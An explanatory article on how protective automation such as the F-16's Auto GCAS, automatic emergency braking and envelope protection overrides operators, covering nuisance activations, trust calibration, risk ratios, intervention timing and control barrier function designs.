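# Designing protective automation that overrides its operator without losing operator trust

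## What a protective override is, and how operators respond to it

In a protective override, a machine replaces, limits or blocks a person's command in order to prevent harm. The operator is the person flying the aircraft, driving the car or instructing the AI assistant. Most of what engineers know about overriding operators comes from aircraft and cars, and three systems illustrate the range fairly well.

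The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on fighters such as the F-16, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the autopilot takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too gently or not at all. It is now common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had kept a pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

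Envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle, bank and load. If the pilot of an airliner with this software holds the stick all the way back, the nose rises only as far as the wings can still support the aircraft. The software blocks the rest of the command because it would cause a stall.

### Warning, limiting and taking control

A warning leaves the operator's command unchanged, so it is not an override. Envelope protection limits the command, so the pilot can still steer, but only up to a boundary. Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds, during which the pilot's inputs do not determine where the aircraft goes. The difference between limiting a command and taking control matters most when the operator is doing nothing. An aircraft with an unconscious pilot, descending gently towards a mountainside, may be well within its speed and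 bank limits, in which case envelope protection will not intervene.

AEB combines these levels of authority in one product. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes three components in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The first only warns the driver of a collision ahead, the second adds braking force when the driver brakes too weakly, and the third brakes by itself when the driver does not respond to the warning.

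*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) is a plan for bringing Auto GCAS to light aircraft. It divides an intervention into four phases: the software detects the threat, alerts the pilot that it is about to act, flies the escape manoeuvre, and stops once the aircraft is clear. For the last phase, designers can have the autopilot stay engaged until the pilot disconnects it, hand the aircraft straight back, or return to whatever state it was in before.

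### How an intervention can go wrong

An activation is a single intervention by a protective system. LeClair and colleagues call an activation warranted when it avoids a real threat with little time to spare, just before manual recovery would require unusual skill or a violent pull.

| Term | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed, but the activation is unnecessary or too early | A pilot flies low up a valley on purpose and is about to turn; the system pulls up first |
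| Erroneous activation | A fault sets the system off | The terrain map contains a hill that does not exist, and the aircraft climbs to avoid it |
| False activation | A car brakes when no collision threatens, whatever the cause | A car brakes hard on an empty motorway as it nears a bridge |
| Missed intervention | The hazard is real, and the system does nothing or acts too late | A car fails to brake for a pedestrian at night |

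The aviation terms classify activations by cause, while the term from the braking rules classifies them by result. Drivers call a false activation phantom braking, and they usually cannot tell whether a sensor failed or the software misread an unusual scene. The categories also do not match exactly. Braking for a stationary lorry a second before the driver would have is a nuisance but not a false activation, because the lorry was there.

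LeClair and colleagues propose classing a nuisance activation as a "minor" failure, provided the pilot doesn't have to do anything to stay safe. They would class an erroneous activation as "major", or "hazardous" at night, in cloud or near the ground, because it can create a danger where there was none. They compare it to a fault in an existing kind of envelope protection, where the software may wrongly detect a stall and push the nose down if ice blocks the probe that measures airspeed. They would class an attempted rescue that ends in a collision as "catastrophic".

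They also distinguish nuisance activations, which happen for predictable reasons, from erroneous ones, which often happen for no reason the pilot can see. The difference matters for trust because a pilot can learn that the system will react to a low pass over a particular ridge, but can't learn to expect an error in the map.

Missed interventions also remain a problem. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its stricter braking standard from 2029 to 2031. It reported in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The same notice asked for data on false-positive braking, so the regulator is worried about both missed and unnecessary braking in the same product.

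### Trust that matches the system

How operators respond to an override depends partly on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it doesn't help. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation.

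Trust in this sense is an attitude that influences reliance, which is a behaviour. Operators' beliefs about the system shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do. Workload, lack of time and confidence in their own skill then affect whether they act on that intention. Operators rely on an ordinary autopilot by switching it on. A protective override already runs in the background, so reliance shows in whether they leave it on, whether they let it finish a recovery or fight the controls, and whether they keep paying attention.

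Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, rather than as high as possible. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the capability, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

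A system can be reliable in one setting and poor in another, so Lee and See argue that trust should be specific to the function and the moment, not just well calibrated on average. A driver whose trust is specific in this way would rely on AEB more at moderate speed in daylight than at high speed in the dark, roughly the conditions in which the 2025 cars had trouble. A driver who trusts the car equally in both conditions will misjudge it in one of them.

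In their account, trust depends on three kinds of information: what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works and whether its methods suit the situation (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. This is awkward for an emergency system, since most operators will never see it perform in an emergency.

Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This was one condition of one study, with automation of constant reliability, but it is evidence against assuming that suspicious operators are necessarily more vigilant and therefore safer.

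### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains.

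A driver who follows the car ahead more closely because AEB will step in is misusing it, and turning it off after two phantom stops is disuse. A manufacturer that tunes the brakes to pass a track test without considering the driver in traffic comes close to abuse. Parasuraman and Riley warn that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so it makes little sense to blame only the operator when a system is disabled.

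They also say that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They argue that these alarms usually happen because designers trade false alarms against missed hazards without considering how rare the hazard is.

### Why most activations are unneeded

Suppose a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, and the system activates unnecessarily once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the operator experiences 100 unnecessary activations and only one useful one, even if the system detects every hazard.

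In general, let h be the number of real hazards per hour, d the probability that the system acts in time when one occurs, and u the number of unneeded activations per hour. Then:

- unneeded activations for each useful one = u / (d × h)
- share of all activations that are useful = (d × h) / (d × h + u)

With h = 0.0001, u = 0.01 and d = 1, the ratio is 100 and the useful share is just under 1%. If the system catches nine hazards in ten, the ratio rises to about 111. For half of all activations to be useful, u would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly the level of h.

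All of this can happen with a good system. The unneeded rate u is the number of harmless situations per hour times the small probability that the system acts in any one of them, and nearly all situations are harmless. If the software checks the scene ten times a second, one unneeded activation in 100 hours means one error in 3.6 million checks. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about warnings in cars: even with high detection and few false alarms, the probability that a given alarm signals a real collision can be quite low.

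The figures in the example are invented, but those for light aircraft are similar. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours for cruising flight over mountains. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, from all causes. A system that just met the goal would produce about 100 nuisance activations for every fatal accident of any kind. The comparison is rough. Counting only collisions with terrain would make the ratio worse, but flying over mountains is more dangerous than average, and some warranted activations would rescue pilots who might have saved themselves.

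A system with 100 nuisance activations for every useful one may still be well worth having if each nuisance causes a moment's irritation and each useful activation saves a life. But at the rates in the example, a pilot who flies 100 hours a year meets an unneeded activation about once a year and a real hazard about once a century. That pilot will very likely experience only nuisance activations, and can reasonably distrust the system on that evidence, even if the distrust is mistaken.

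After enough false alarms, people ignore the true one, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit alerts, cites earlier work in which the human and the alarm together could do better than the human alone only while the false alarm rate stayed fairly low. Unlike an alarm, an override acts whether or not anyone heeds it, but an annoyed operator can switch it off.

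### The design problem

Acting later avoids some unnecessary interventions, but it leaves less time and distance for a rescue to work. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, gives two reasons why early alerts are more often unnecessary. The sensors may have identified a hazard that is not there, or a real hazard may stop being a threat, for example because the car ahead turns off or the pilot pulls up unprompted. Waiting gives some of these cases time to resolve. For Auto GCAS, the window for acting is the nuisance budget, the time between when a recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment it would still clear the ground.

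Engineers who build these systems mostly agree that avoiding interference with the operator should take priority over preventing accidents. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the guide to an open-source version, ranks the requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid collisions. The project puts avoiding collisions last, although that is the system's purpose, because pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes with normal flying, and it will then provide no benefit.

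The risk ratio is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A value below one means the system helps, and an aircraft with the system switched off has a ratio of one. Suppose one design intervenes early and prevents 95% of collisions when it is on, while another waits longer and prevents 80%. The first would do better in any test in which the system is always on. But if half the operators switch off the first design and only 5% switch off the second, the first prevents 47.5% of collisions across the whole fleet and the second prevents 76%.

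## Deciding whether to take control or only warn

An unneeded override is worse for the operator than an unneeded warning. A driver can ignore a beep, but not a car that brakes by itself in traffic. Designers therefore need a reason to let the system take control. The main reasons are that the operator may be unable to respond, there is too little time to respond, or warnings have already failed.

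A warning prevents an accident only if the operator is able to act, believes the warning, and makes the right correction in time. If the chances of these are, for example, 95%, 80% and 80%, the warning prevents about 61% of accidents. A clearer warning might persuade more operators and speed up their reactions, but it cannot help an operator who is unconscious.

The machine also has to do better than the person would. LeClair and colleagues argue that Auto GCAS must avoid the ground at least as often as pilots would from the same point. Whether it does depends on how much time is left. An alert pilot with ten seconds to spare hardly needs help, but with one second left the autopilot will usually do better.

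### Why warnings failed in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Shapiro describes a 2016 case in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine. A student in an F-16 passed out while turning at more than 8 g (eight times normal gravity), and the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover, but the warnings had no effect because the student was unconscious. By the instructor's estimate, the student had less than four seconds to live when Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a 5 g climb.

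The automation also can't rely on an unconscious pilot waking up in time. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that one dive from 17,000 feet took about 15 seconds, and that pilots often stay incapacitated for much longer.

A disoriented pilot is awake but has a false sense of which way is up, and may hear the warning and still make things worse, for example by pulling back on the stick while upside down, which takes the aircraft towards the ground. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, surveyed the engineers who built Auto GCAS and traced the system's history. They write that ground warnings can fail when pilots are incapacitated or disoriented, misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre, and that nuisance warnings lead pilots to turn the equipment off.

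There was also direct evidence that warnings had stopped helping to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Niedober and colleagues, a US defence safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite the addition of numerous ground warning systems. The council was not neutral, because it was making a business case for Auto GCAS. Niedober and colleagues also credit ground warnings with a large reduction in CFIT accidents in aviation generally. The accidents that remained seem to be those in which the pilot could not or did not respond to a warning.

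### What Auto GCAS has achieved

The latest official count comes from *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also says that controlled flight into terrain causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. By those figures, the system would be able to prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

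The 98% is a developer's estimate of what the system can do, not a measured fall in accidents. The automatic recoveries did happen, but counting each one as a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered unaided. That judgement is easier to accept for an unconscious student than for a distracted pilot who might have looked up in time. Even in the 2016 case, the instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the software had pulled up, and worked it out from the cockpit recording after landing.

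A count of saves also leaves out the ground collisions that equipped aircraft still had and the hours they flew. Shapiro reports an Air Force forecast that allows a rough check. When the system had four saves, the Air Force used historical accident rates to predict that it would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. AFRL's count of pilots saved has already passed 10, although it may include pilots of other types of aircraft.

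### What automatic braking has achieved

Cars allow a more direct comparison because manufacturers have sold both warnings and automatic brakes. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) used police reports from 22 US states for 2010–2014 to compare cars that had an optional warning, with or without autonomous emergency braking (AEB), with cars of the same models without the option. The study also compared Volvos that had standard low-speed AEB with similar cars from other makers. The Volvo system worked only up to 19 mph and braked without warning the driver first.

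| System | Hitting the car ahead | Hitting the car ahead, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning plus braking | −50% | −56% | +20% |

Adding braking to the warning nearly doubled the reduction in crashes and nearly tripled the reduction in crashes with injuries. Some of the injury benefit probably comes from cars that still crash, but more slowly. The Volvo result suggests that braking without a warning does better than a warning without braking, though the comparison was between different cars.

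People who pay for safety options may be more careful drivers, which could account for some of the benefit. The insurers' institute pointed out in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) that most of the cars in the study also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and may have contributed.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA share data, ran a much larger study. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, with police reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they hit the car ahead. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. PARTS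 suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB may not be designed to handle. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

PARTS had no mileage data, so it estimated exposure from crashes in which another car hit the vehicle from behind, assuming that AEB does not affect these. Suppose that for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars without AEB hit the car ahead 100 times and cars with AEB do so 50 times. The estimated reduction would then be 50%.

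The assumption is hard to reconcile with Cicchino's finding that cars with warning and braking were hit from behind 20% more often. If that were also true of the cars in the PARTS study, the real reduction would be about 39%, since 0.509 × 1.2 is 0.61. PARTS cites research using mileage data to support its method, so 39% is better treated as a pessimistic figure. In the other direction, the PARTS estimate understates what AEB does when it is running, because PARTS knew whether a car had AEB but not whether the driver had left it on. That estimate is arguably more useful, though, to a designer who wants to know how an override performs with real drivers.

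All the cars with AEB in the PARTS study also had a warning, so the study can't separate the effect of braking from that of the warning. It can separate the effects of warning and steering for lane departure, but the evidence there is weaker. A warning alone reduced single-car crashes in which the car left the road by 2%, which was not statistically significant. A warning plus automatic steering reduced them by 5%, but the confidence intervals overlap. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists also had a fairly small effect, reducing injury crashes by 8.5%.

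Insurance data give lower figures because they cover many kinds of crash. In *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), IIHS reported on claims for Mazdas from model years 2015–2023. Cars with a feature bundle whose only crash-avoidance feature was AEB had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars with the fullest bundle, which included a newer version of AEB and automatic braking in reverse, had 39% fewer.

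Warnings can still be useful. USDOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises a study of commercial fleets in which collision warnings alone were associated with 22% fewer crashes. A professional driver on a motorway is usually awake and has some distance in which to react, and a warning should work best under those conditions.

### The risk ratio

A fall in the crashes that a system targets is not the whole of its effect, because an override can also cause crashes. The risk ratio takes account of both. LeClair and colleagues divide the collisions that still happen with the system into three parts:

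risk ratio = (collisions outside its reach + collisions it fails to resolve + collisions it causes) / collisions without it

The system is not designed to prevent every collision. For instance, Auto GCAS may be inactive when the landing gear is down, because a landing aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. A collision is unresolved if the system tries to prevent it and fails. The system causes a collision if it puts a safe aircraft in danger, as flight-control software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

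LeClair and colleagues invert the ratio in their text, describing it as the risk without the system divided by the risk with it. Their formula puts the two risks in the correct order, and their explanation of high and low values matches the formula.

Suppose a fleet without the system would have 100 ground collisions over some period. With the system, 10 happen outside its reach, 5 happen despite an attempted rescue, and the system causes 2. The ratio is 17/100, or 0.17. If engineers then make the system more aggressive, failed rescues might fall from 5 to 1 while the collisions it causes rise from 2 to 8. The ratio would rise to 0.19, even though the system would resolve almost every threat within its reach.

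Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports on tests of four 2026 models by AAA, the US motoring organisation. AAA found that AEB prevented collisions in standardised scenarios, but three of the cars failed to avoid some intersection crashes with vehicles turning into their path. Such a crash adds to the ratio whether it counts as out of reach or unresolved, which depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

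The cars in Cicchino's study may also show how a system can cause collisions. If a car without the system is as likely to be hit from behind as to hit the car ahead, then with the system, 100 crashes of each kind become 120 in which it is hit from behind and 50 in which it hits the car ahead. The ratio for all rear-end crashes is then 0.85, compared with 0.50 for hitting the car ahead. The 20% increase in being hit from behind is a single finding, may not be due to the braking, and should shrink as more of the cars behind get AEB. But a study that counted only the crashes AEB is meant to prevent would not have included it.

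LeClair and colleagues would set stricter limits on causing danger than on failing to prevent it. They would let Auto GCAS fail to function up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Erroneous activations that create a risk of collision could happen no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise. They reason that a failed rescue leaves the pilot in an existing danger, whereas an erroneous activation creates a new one. Even the strictest limit is about equal to the rate of fatal accidents from all causes in US general aviation, so the proposal depends on pilots noticing nearly all the dangerous activations and disconnecting the system in time.

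### Why protection comes last

Shapiro gives the Air Force's definitions of the three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. To do no harm, the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or otherwise put them in danger. To avoid impeding the pilot, it must stay in the background during low flying, weapons delivery, air combat and close formation.

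The ranking matters when the aims conflict. Near a runway, for example, a mistaken manoeuvre is especially dangerous because the aircraft is already low, so LeClair and colleagues suggest suppressing activations aggressively during take-off and landing. The system will then not help some pilots who are about to hit the ground short of the runway.

One argument for putting protection last is that the system can do harm or get in the way during every hour of flight, but can prevent a collision only in the rare seconds before one. Another is that pilots may switch it off, and even a few doing so can outweigh a gain in protection. In the example above, the original system prevents 83 of 100 collisions. Reducing failed rescues from 5 to 1, without causing any more collisions, would raise that to 87. But if the change led 5% of pilots to switch the system off, the fleet would have slightly more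 collisions than before.

The ranking can't be absolute, since a system that never acted would do no harm and impede no one, but would also prevent no collisions. LeClair and colleagues say a system that caused no collisions but rarely prevented one would not be worth its cost, and they propose limiting nuisance and erroneous activations rather than requiring that there be none. In practice, designers treat the first two aims as limits and try to prevent as many collisions as they can within them.

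### The objection about preventable deaths

A critic could object that this order accepts deaths that engineers know how to prevent. When a pilot dies in a crash while the system is suppressed, or because it waited too long, part of the reason is that the designers did not want to annoy other pilots. Death is a far worse harm than annoyance, and different people may suffer each.

The usual answer is that the alternative is worse, because nobody will field a system that operators don't accept, or operators will turn it off. Defenders can cite the history of Auto GCAS, which took thirty years to reach the squadrons.

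Niedober and colleagues date the first research to 1984, on an experimental F-16. The first version worked only in limited flight conditions and used a radar altimeter to find the ground. Engineers added a digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992, but until 1997 the Air Force treated the system as support equipment for other tests. Funding ran out in 1996, and the team found a partner in Sweden. In 1997 the two countries ran flight tests to learn when pilots would consider a recovery a nuisance, and in 1998 they tested a version that covered all flight conditions.

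The system still did not go into service. In 2001 a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their jet flew into the ground. Their aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. A later commander of George's squadron said it could have saved them, according to the Air Force Reserve Command.

Shapiro blames much of the delay on bad accident analysis. Shapiro says that the system was fully functional in the early 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with a first full version in 1998, and that the Air Force halted the programme because of data on disorientation accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier study had not related accidents to hours flown. After including those hours, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or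 mechanical failure. That year, the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. Funding followed in 2006–07, and tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The F-16 fleet began to receive the system in 2014.

This history is good evidence that a life-saving system can go unused for decades, but much weaker evidence that annoyance was the reason. The Air Force lacked money, gave the work low priority and misread its own accident data, and the system entered service 17 years after the nuisance tests. The ground warnings that pilots switched off support the argument better, because there the nuisance directly caused the loss of protection. The delay also counts partly against the defenders, since people died while a promising system went unused.

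The same dispute is now under way over cars. NHTSA wants the two-year delay to its stricter braking standard partly so that drivers will trust the systems. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers road users. Less is at stake in each vehicle than with Auto GCAS, because nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB. But the voluntary pledge requires little of these systems. According to IIHS, a car can qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, while the federal standard requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

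## Choosing the moment to intervene

Designers who let a system take control must also decide how long it should wait. In the 1990s, designers of ground collision avoidance systems had little guidance on this. According to *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998), only one criterion existed for telling a valid warning from a nuisance.

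### How the Auto GCAS team found its threshold

The Auto GCAS team based its threshold on how pilots behave. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions, pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated how anxious they had felt as they began to pull up. The team used the ratings to check the pilots' timing, since a pilot who felt alarmed had probably waited longer than intended, and one who felt calm had probably pulled up too soon.

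Niedober and colleagues report that a single equation approximated the results. Pilots accept an automatic recovery if it begins no more than 1.5 seconds (the nuisance budget) before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still miss the ground.

Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground. For example, Bice, Howard and Skoog (1990), in *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, patented a system that calculates how much height a recovery would lose and starts the recovery at a corresponding altitude. Height is a poor measure of what pilots tolerate, because the time an aircraft takes to descend through a given margin depends on its descent rate. An aircraft descending at 100 m/s covers 150 m in 1.5 seconds, but at 35 m/s it takes over four seconds, nearly three times what the pilots accepted.

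The 1.5 seconds is still an approximation. The pilots in the tests were alert and knew the terrain was there. Pilots also add their own safety margin when they are less sure of the situation, such as in turbulence or poor visibility, so the same pilot would probably accept an earlier recovery in those conditions.

It is also unclear how far the figure applies beyond fighters. Niedober and colleagues argue that it should be the same for all aircraft, because differences in agility already affect when the last moment comes. But Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, describes the threshold as a result for fighters and looks for one for heavy aircraft. The argument for a universal figure is plausible, but it assumes that transport crews are as comfortable close to the ground as fighter pilots, which seems doubtful.

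### Why a recovery must be aggressive and timely

The tests also showed that pilots judge a recovery by how hard the aircraft manoeuvres. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe an acceptable recovery as aggressive and timely. Such a recovery uses a significant part of the aircraft's available manoeuvring capability, and starts late enough not to be a nuisance but early enough to miss the ground.

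The two requirements are linked because a gentle recovery has to start earlier than a hard one. A pilot who could still escape by pulling harder will see the early intervention as unnecessary.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, so it loses 100 m of height every second. If it pulls up at n g, about 1 g of the pull goes into supporting its weight, and the rest bends its path into an arc of radius:

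R = V² / ((n − 1) × 9.81)

By the time the aircraft is level, it has lost a height of R × (1 − cos 30°).

| Pull-up | Radius of the arc | Height lost | Time to level out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 g | 4,077 m | 546 m | 10.7 s |
| 5 g | 1,019 m | 137 m | 2.7 s |
| 9 g | 510 m | 68 m | 1.3 s |

The 2 g pull-up needs 409 m more height than the 5 g pull-up, so it has to start about 4 seconds earlier. That is much too early for a pilot who can pull 5 g, who would see the intervention as a nuisance.

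The calculation assumes constant speed, wings that are already level and a pull that reaches full strength at once. It subtracts 1 g for weight throughout, although slightly less of the weight acts against the pull while the aircraft is diving. With the point-mass equations of motion that Gahan gives, which account for this, the height losses fall to 513 m for 2 g and 134 m for 5 g, and the difference in starting time is 3.8 seconds.

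Auto GCAS pulls up at 5 g on the F-16, although the aircraft can pull harder. Gahan explains that the designers limited the pull because the pilot may already be unconscious. In one example, increasing the pull from 2 g to 5 g lets the system wait 4 seconds longer before intervening, but increasing it further to 9 g would add only another 0.7 seconds.

### How the software finds the last moment

The software does not wait until the aircraft's present course leads into the ground and then react. It repeatedly calculates where the aircraft would go if the recovery started now. On the F-16 it does this about 12 times a second, as follows:

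1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the path of a recovery in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls 5 g.
3. It builds a profile of the terrain near that path.
4. It compares the path with the profile, including a safety margin.
5. If the path still clears the terrain, it leaves the pilot in control. If the path is about to touch the margin, it starts the recovery.

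A pilot can therefore dive steeply towards a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a hard pull-up would still work. The system activates only when it is almost too late to pull up.

The safety margin is necessary because the software can't calculate the last moment exactly. The navigation system may place the aircraft slightly off its true position, the map may be wrong, and the aircraft may not follow the predicted path. Niedober and colleagues say that the 1.5 seconds came to cover all these errors together. With a larger combined margin, the system would act early enough to annoy pilots, so a more accurate map reduces nuisance activations.

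The F-16 software sets aside half a second for uncertainty in its calculations and in the manoeuvre. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends 50 m in that time, which leaves at most 100 m for the other errors.

A NASA project that fitted a similar system to a small drone combined the errors by this formula, which Gahan reproduces:

margin = navigation error + √(map error² + path error²)

With errors of 10 m, 30 m and 40 m respectively, the margin is 60 m, compared with 80 m if the engineers had added all three. They use a square root because independent errors are seldom at their worst at the same time.

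The map also requires a compromise because it stores ground height only at separate points, typically 30 m or 90 m apart. The F-16 software searches a strip of terrain wider than the aircraft's path, and such a search uses the highest point at each distance. This protects an aircraft that is slightly off its calculated position. But Gahan points out that it can also hide a gap between two hills that the pilot could safely fly through, causing an activation the pilot would consider a nuisance.

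### Why a warning cannot wait as long

Niedober and colleagues also use the nuisance budget to argue for automatic recovery. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning therefore has to come at least 2 seconds before the last moment to recover, but pilots regard anything more than 1.5 seconds before it as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance, and that designers must remove the pilot's reaction time by automating the recovery.

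The conclusion depends on the figure for reaction time. According to Gahan, the US Navy's ground warning system allows the pilot only 1.3 seconds to respond. A warning based on that figure could in principle fit within the time available, but it would leave 0.2 seconds to cover all errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path. It would also come too late for any pilot who took 2 seconds to respond. The argument therefore holds in practice, though "impossible" is a little strong.

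Designers can also combine a warning with automatic intervention. In the Swedish Gripen fighter, the pilot receives a pull-up instruction 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before automatic recovery begins. The F-16 has no such instruction, but its display shows a silent cue as automatic recovery approaches.

### Using a constraint in place of a predicted path

Predicting a recovery path many times a second takes a lot of computation. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) propose a method that doesn't require these predictions. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. Here that quantity, b, is the aircraft's height above a buffer zone that extends 100 m above the terrain.

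At each moment, the aircraft's motion must satisfy the following condition:

a + k₂v + k₁b ≥ 0

Here v is the rate of climb (negative in a descent), a is the vertical acceleration, and k₁ and k₂ are positive numbers that the designers choose. High above the ground, b is large and the aircraft can descend quickly. As b shrinks, the condition allows only slower descents. The software selects the pitch command closest to the pilot's that satisfies the condition, so it changes nothing while the pilot's command satisfies it.

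The lowest values Altunkaya and Özkol allow are k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 4. At these values, an aircraft descending steadily at 100 m/s reaches the limit 100 m above the buffer. Larger values make the system wait longer and pull harder. They chose the values in advance for different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, favouring strong, continuous pulls that bring the aircraft down to the buffer but not through it.

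The mathematics guarantees that the aircraft will stay out of the buffer if it starts high enough for its rate of descent and can always produce the acceleration that the condition requires. The second assumption is demanding because the required vertical acceleration in the example peaks at about 7.5 g, on top of the 1 g that supports the aircraft's weight. A separate layer of envelope protection will reduce the pull if necessary, even if the aircraft then enters the buffer. The derivation also assumes that the wings are level and the aircraft isn't slipping sideways, but many of the simulated dives began with the aircraft steeply banked or upside down.

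Altunkaya and Özkol tested the method on a simulated F-16 in 850 random dives, and it avoided the ground in 849. The one failure began at 1,121 m, with the aircraft flying at 330 m/s, its nose 65 degrees down and its wings banked 97 degrees. The aircraft pulled 9 g and still crashed. By the approximation used above, a 9 g pull-up from that dive loses about 800 m. That leaves roughly one second to roll level and build up the pull, so probably no system could have done much better.

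This is good evidence that the method can recover an aircraft from a dive, but no pilots took part, so it doesn't show whether they would find the system a nuisance. Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free recovery as one that uses the maximum command and just reaches the buffer, then check how closely the simulated recoveries match that definition. All 850 runs began in a dive over flat ground, so they don't measure how often the system would interfere with ordinary low flying. Two further scenarios used hilly terrain, but it was artificial.

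The fixed buffer also brings back the problem of measuring nuisance by height. In a 10-degree dive at 200 m/s, at the edge of the range they tested, the aircraft takes 2.9 seconds to descend 100 m. A system that protects the buffer will therefore act almost 3 seconds earlier than it needs to in order to miss the ground, about twice the nuisance budget. A smaller buffer would reduce the problem but leave less room for errors in the map.

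### Aircraft that cannot pull hard

A transport aircraft or bomber can't make a 5 g pull-up. If its automatic system could escape only by climbing, the system would have to act very early near high ground and would often interrupt a crew who were about to turn. Designers can delay the intervention by letting the system escape in several directions.

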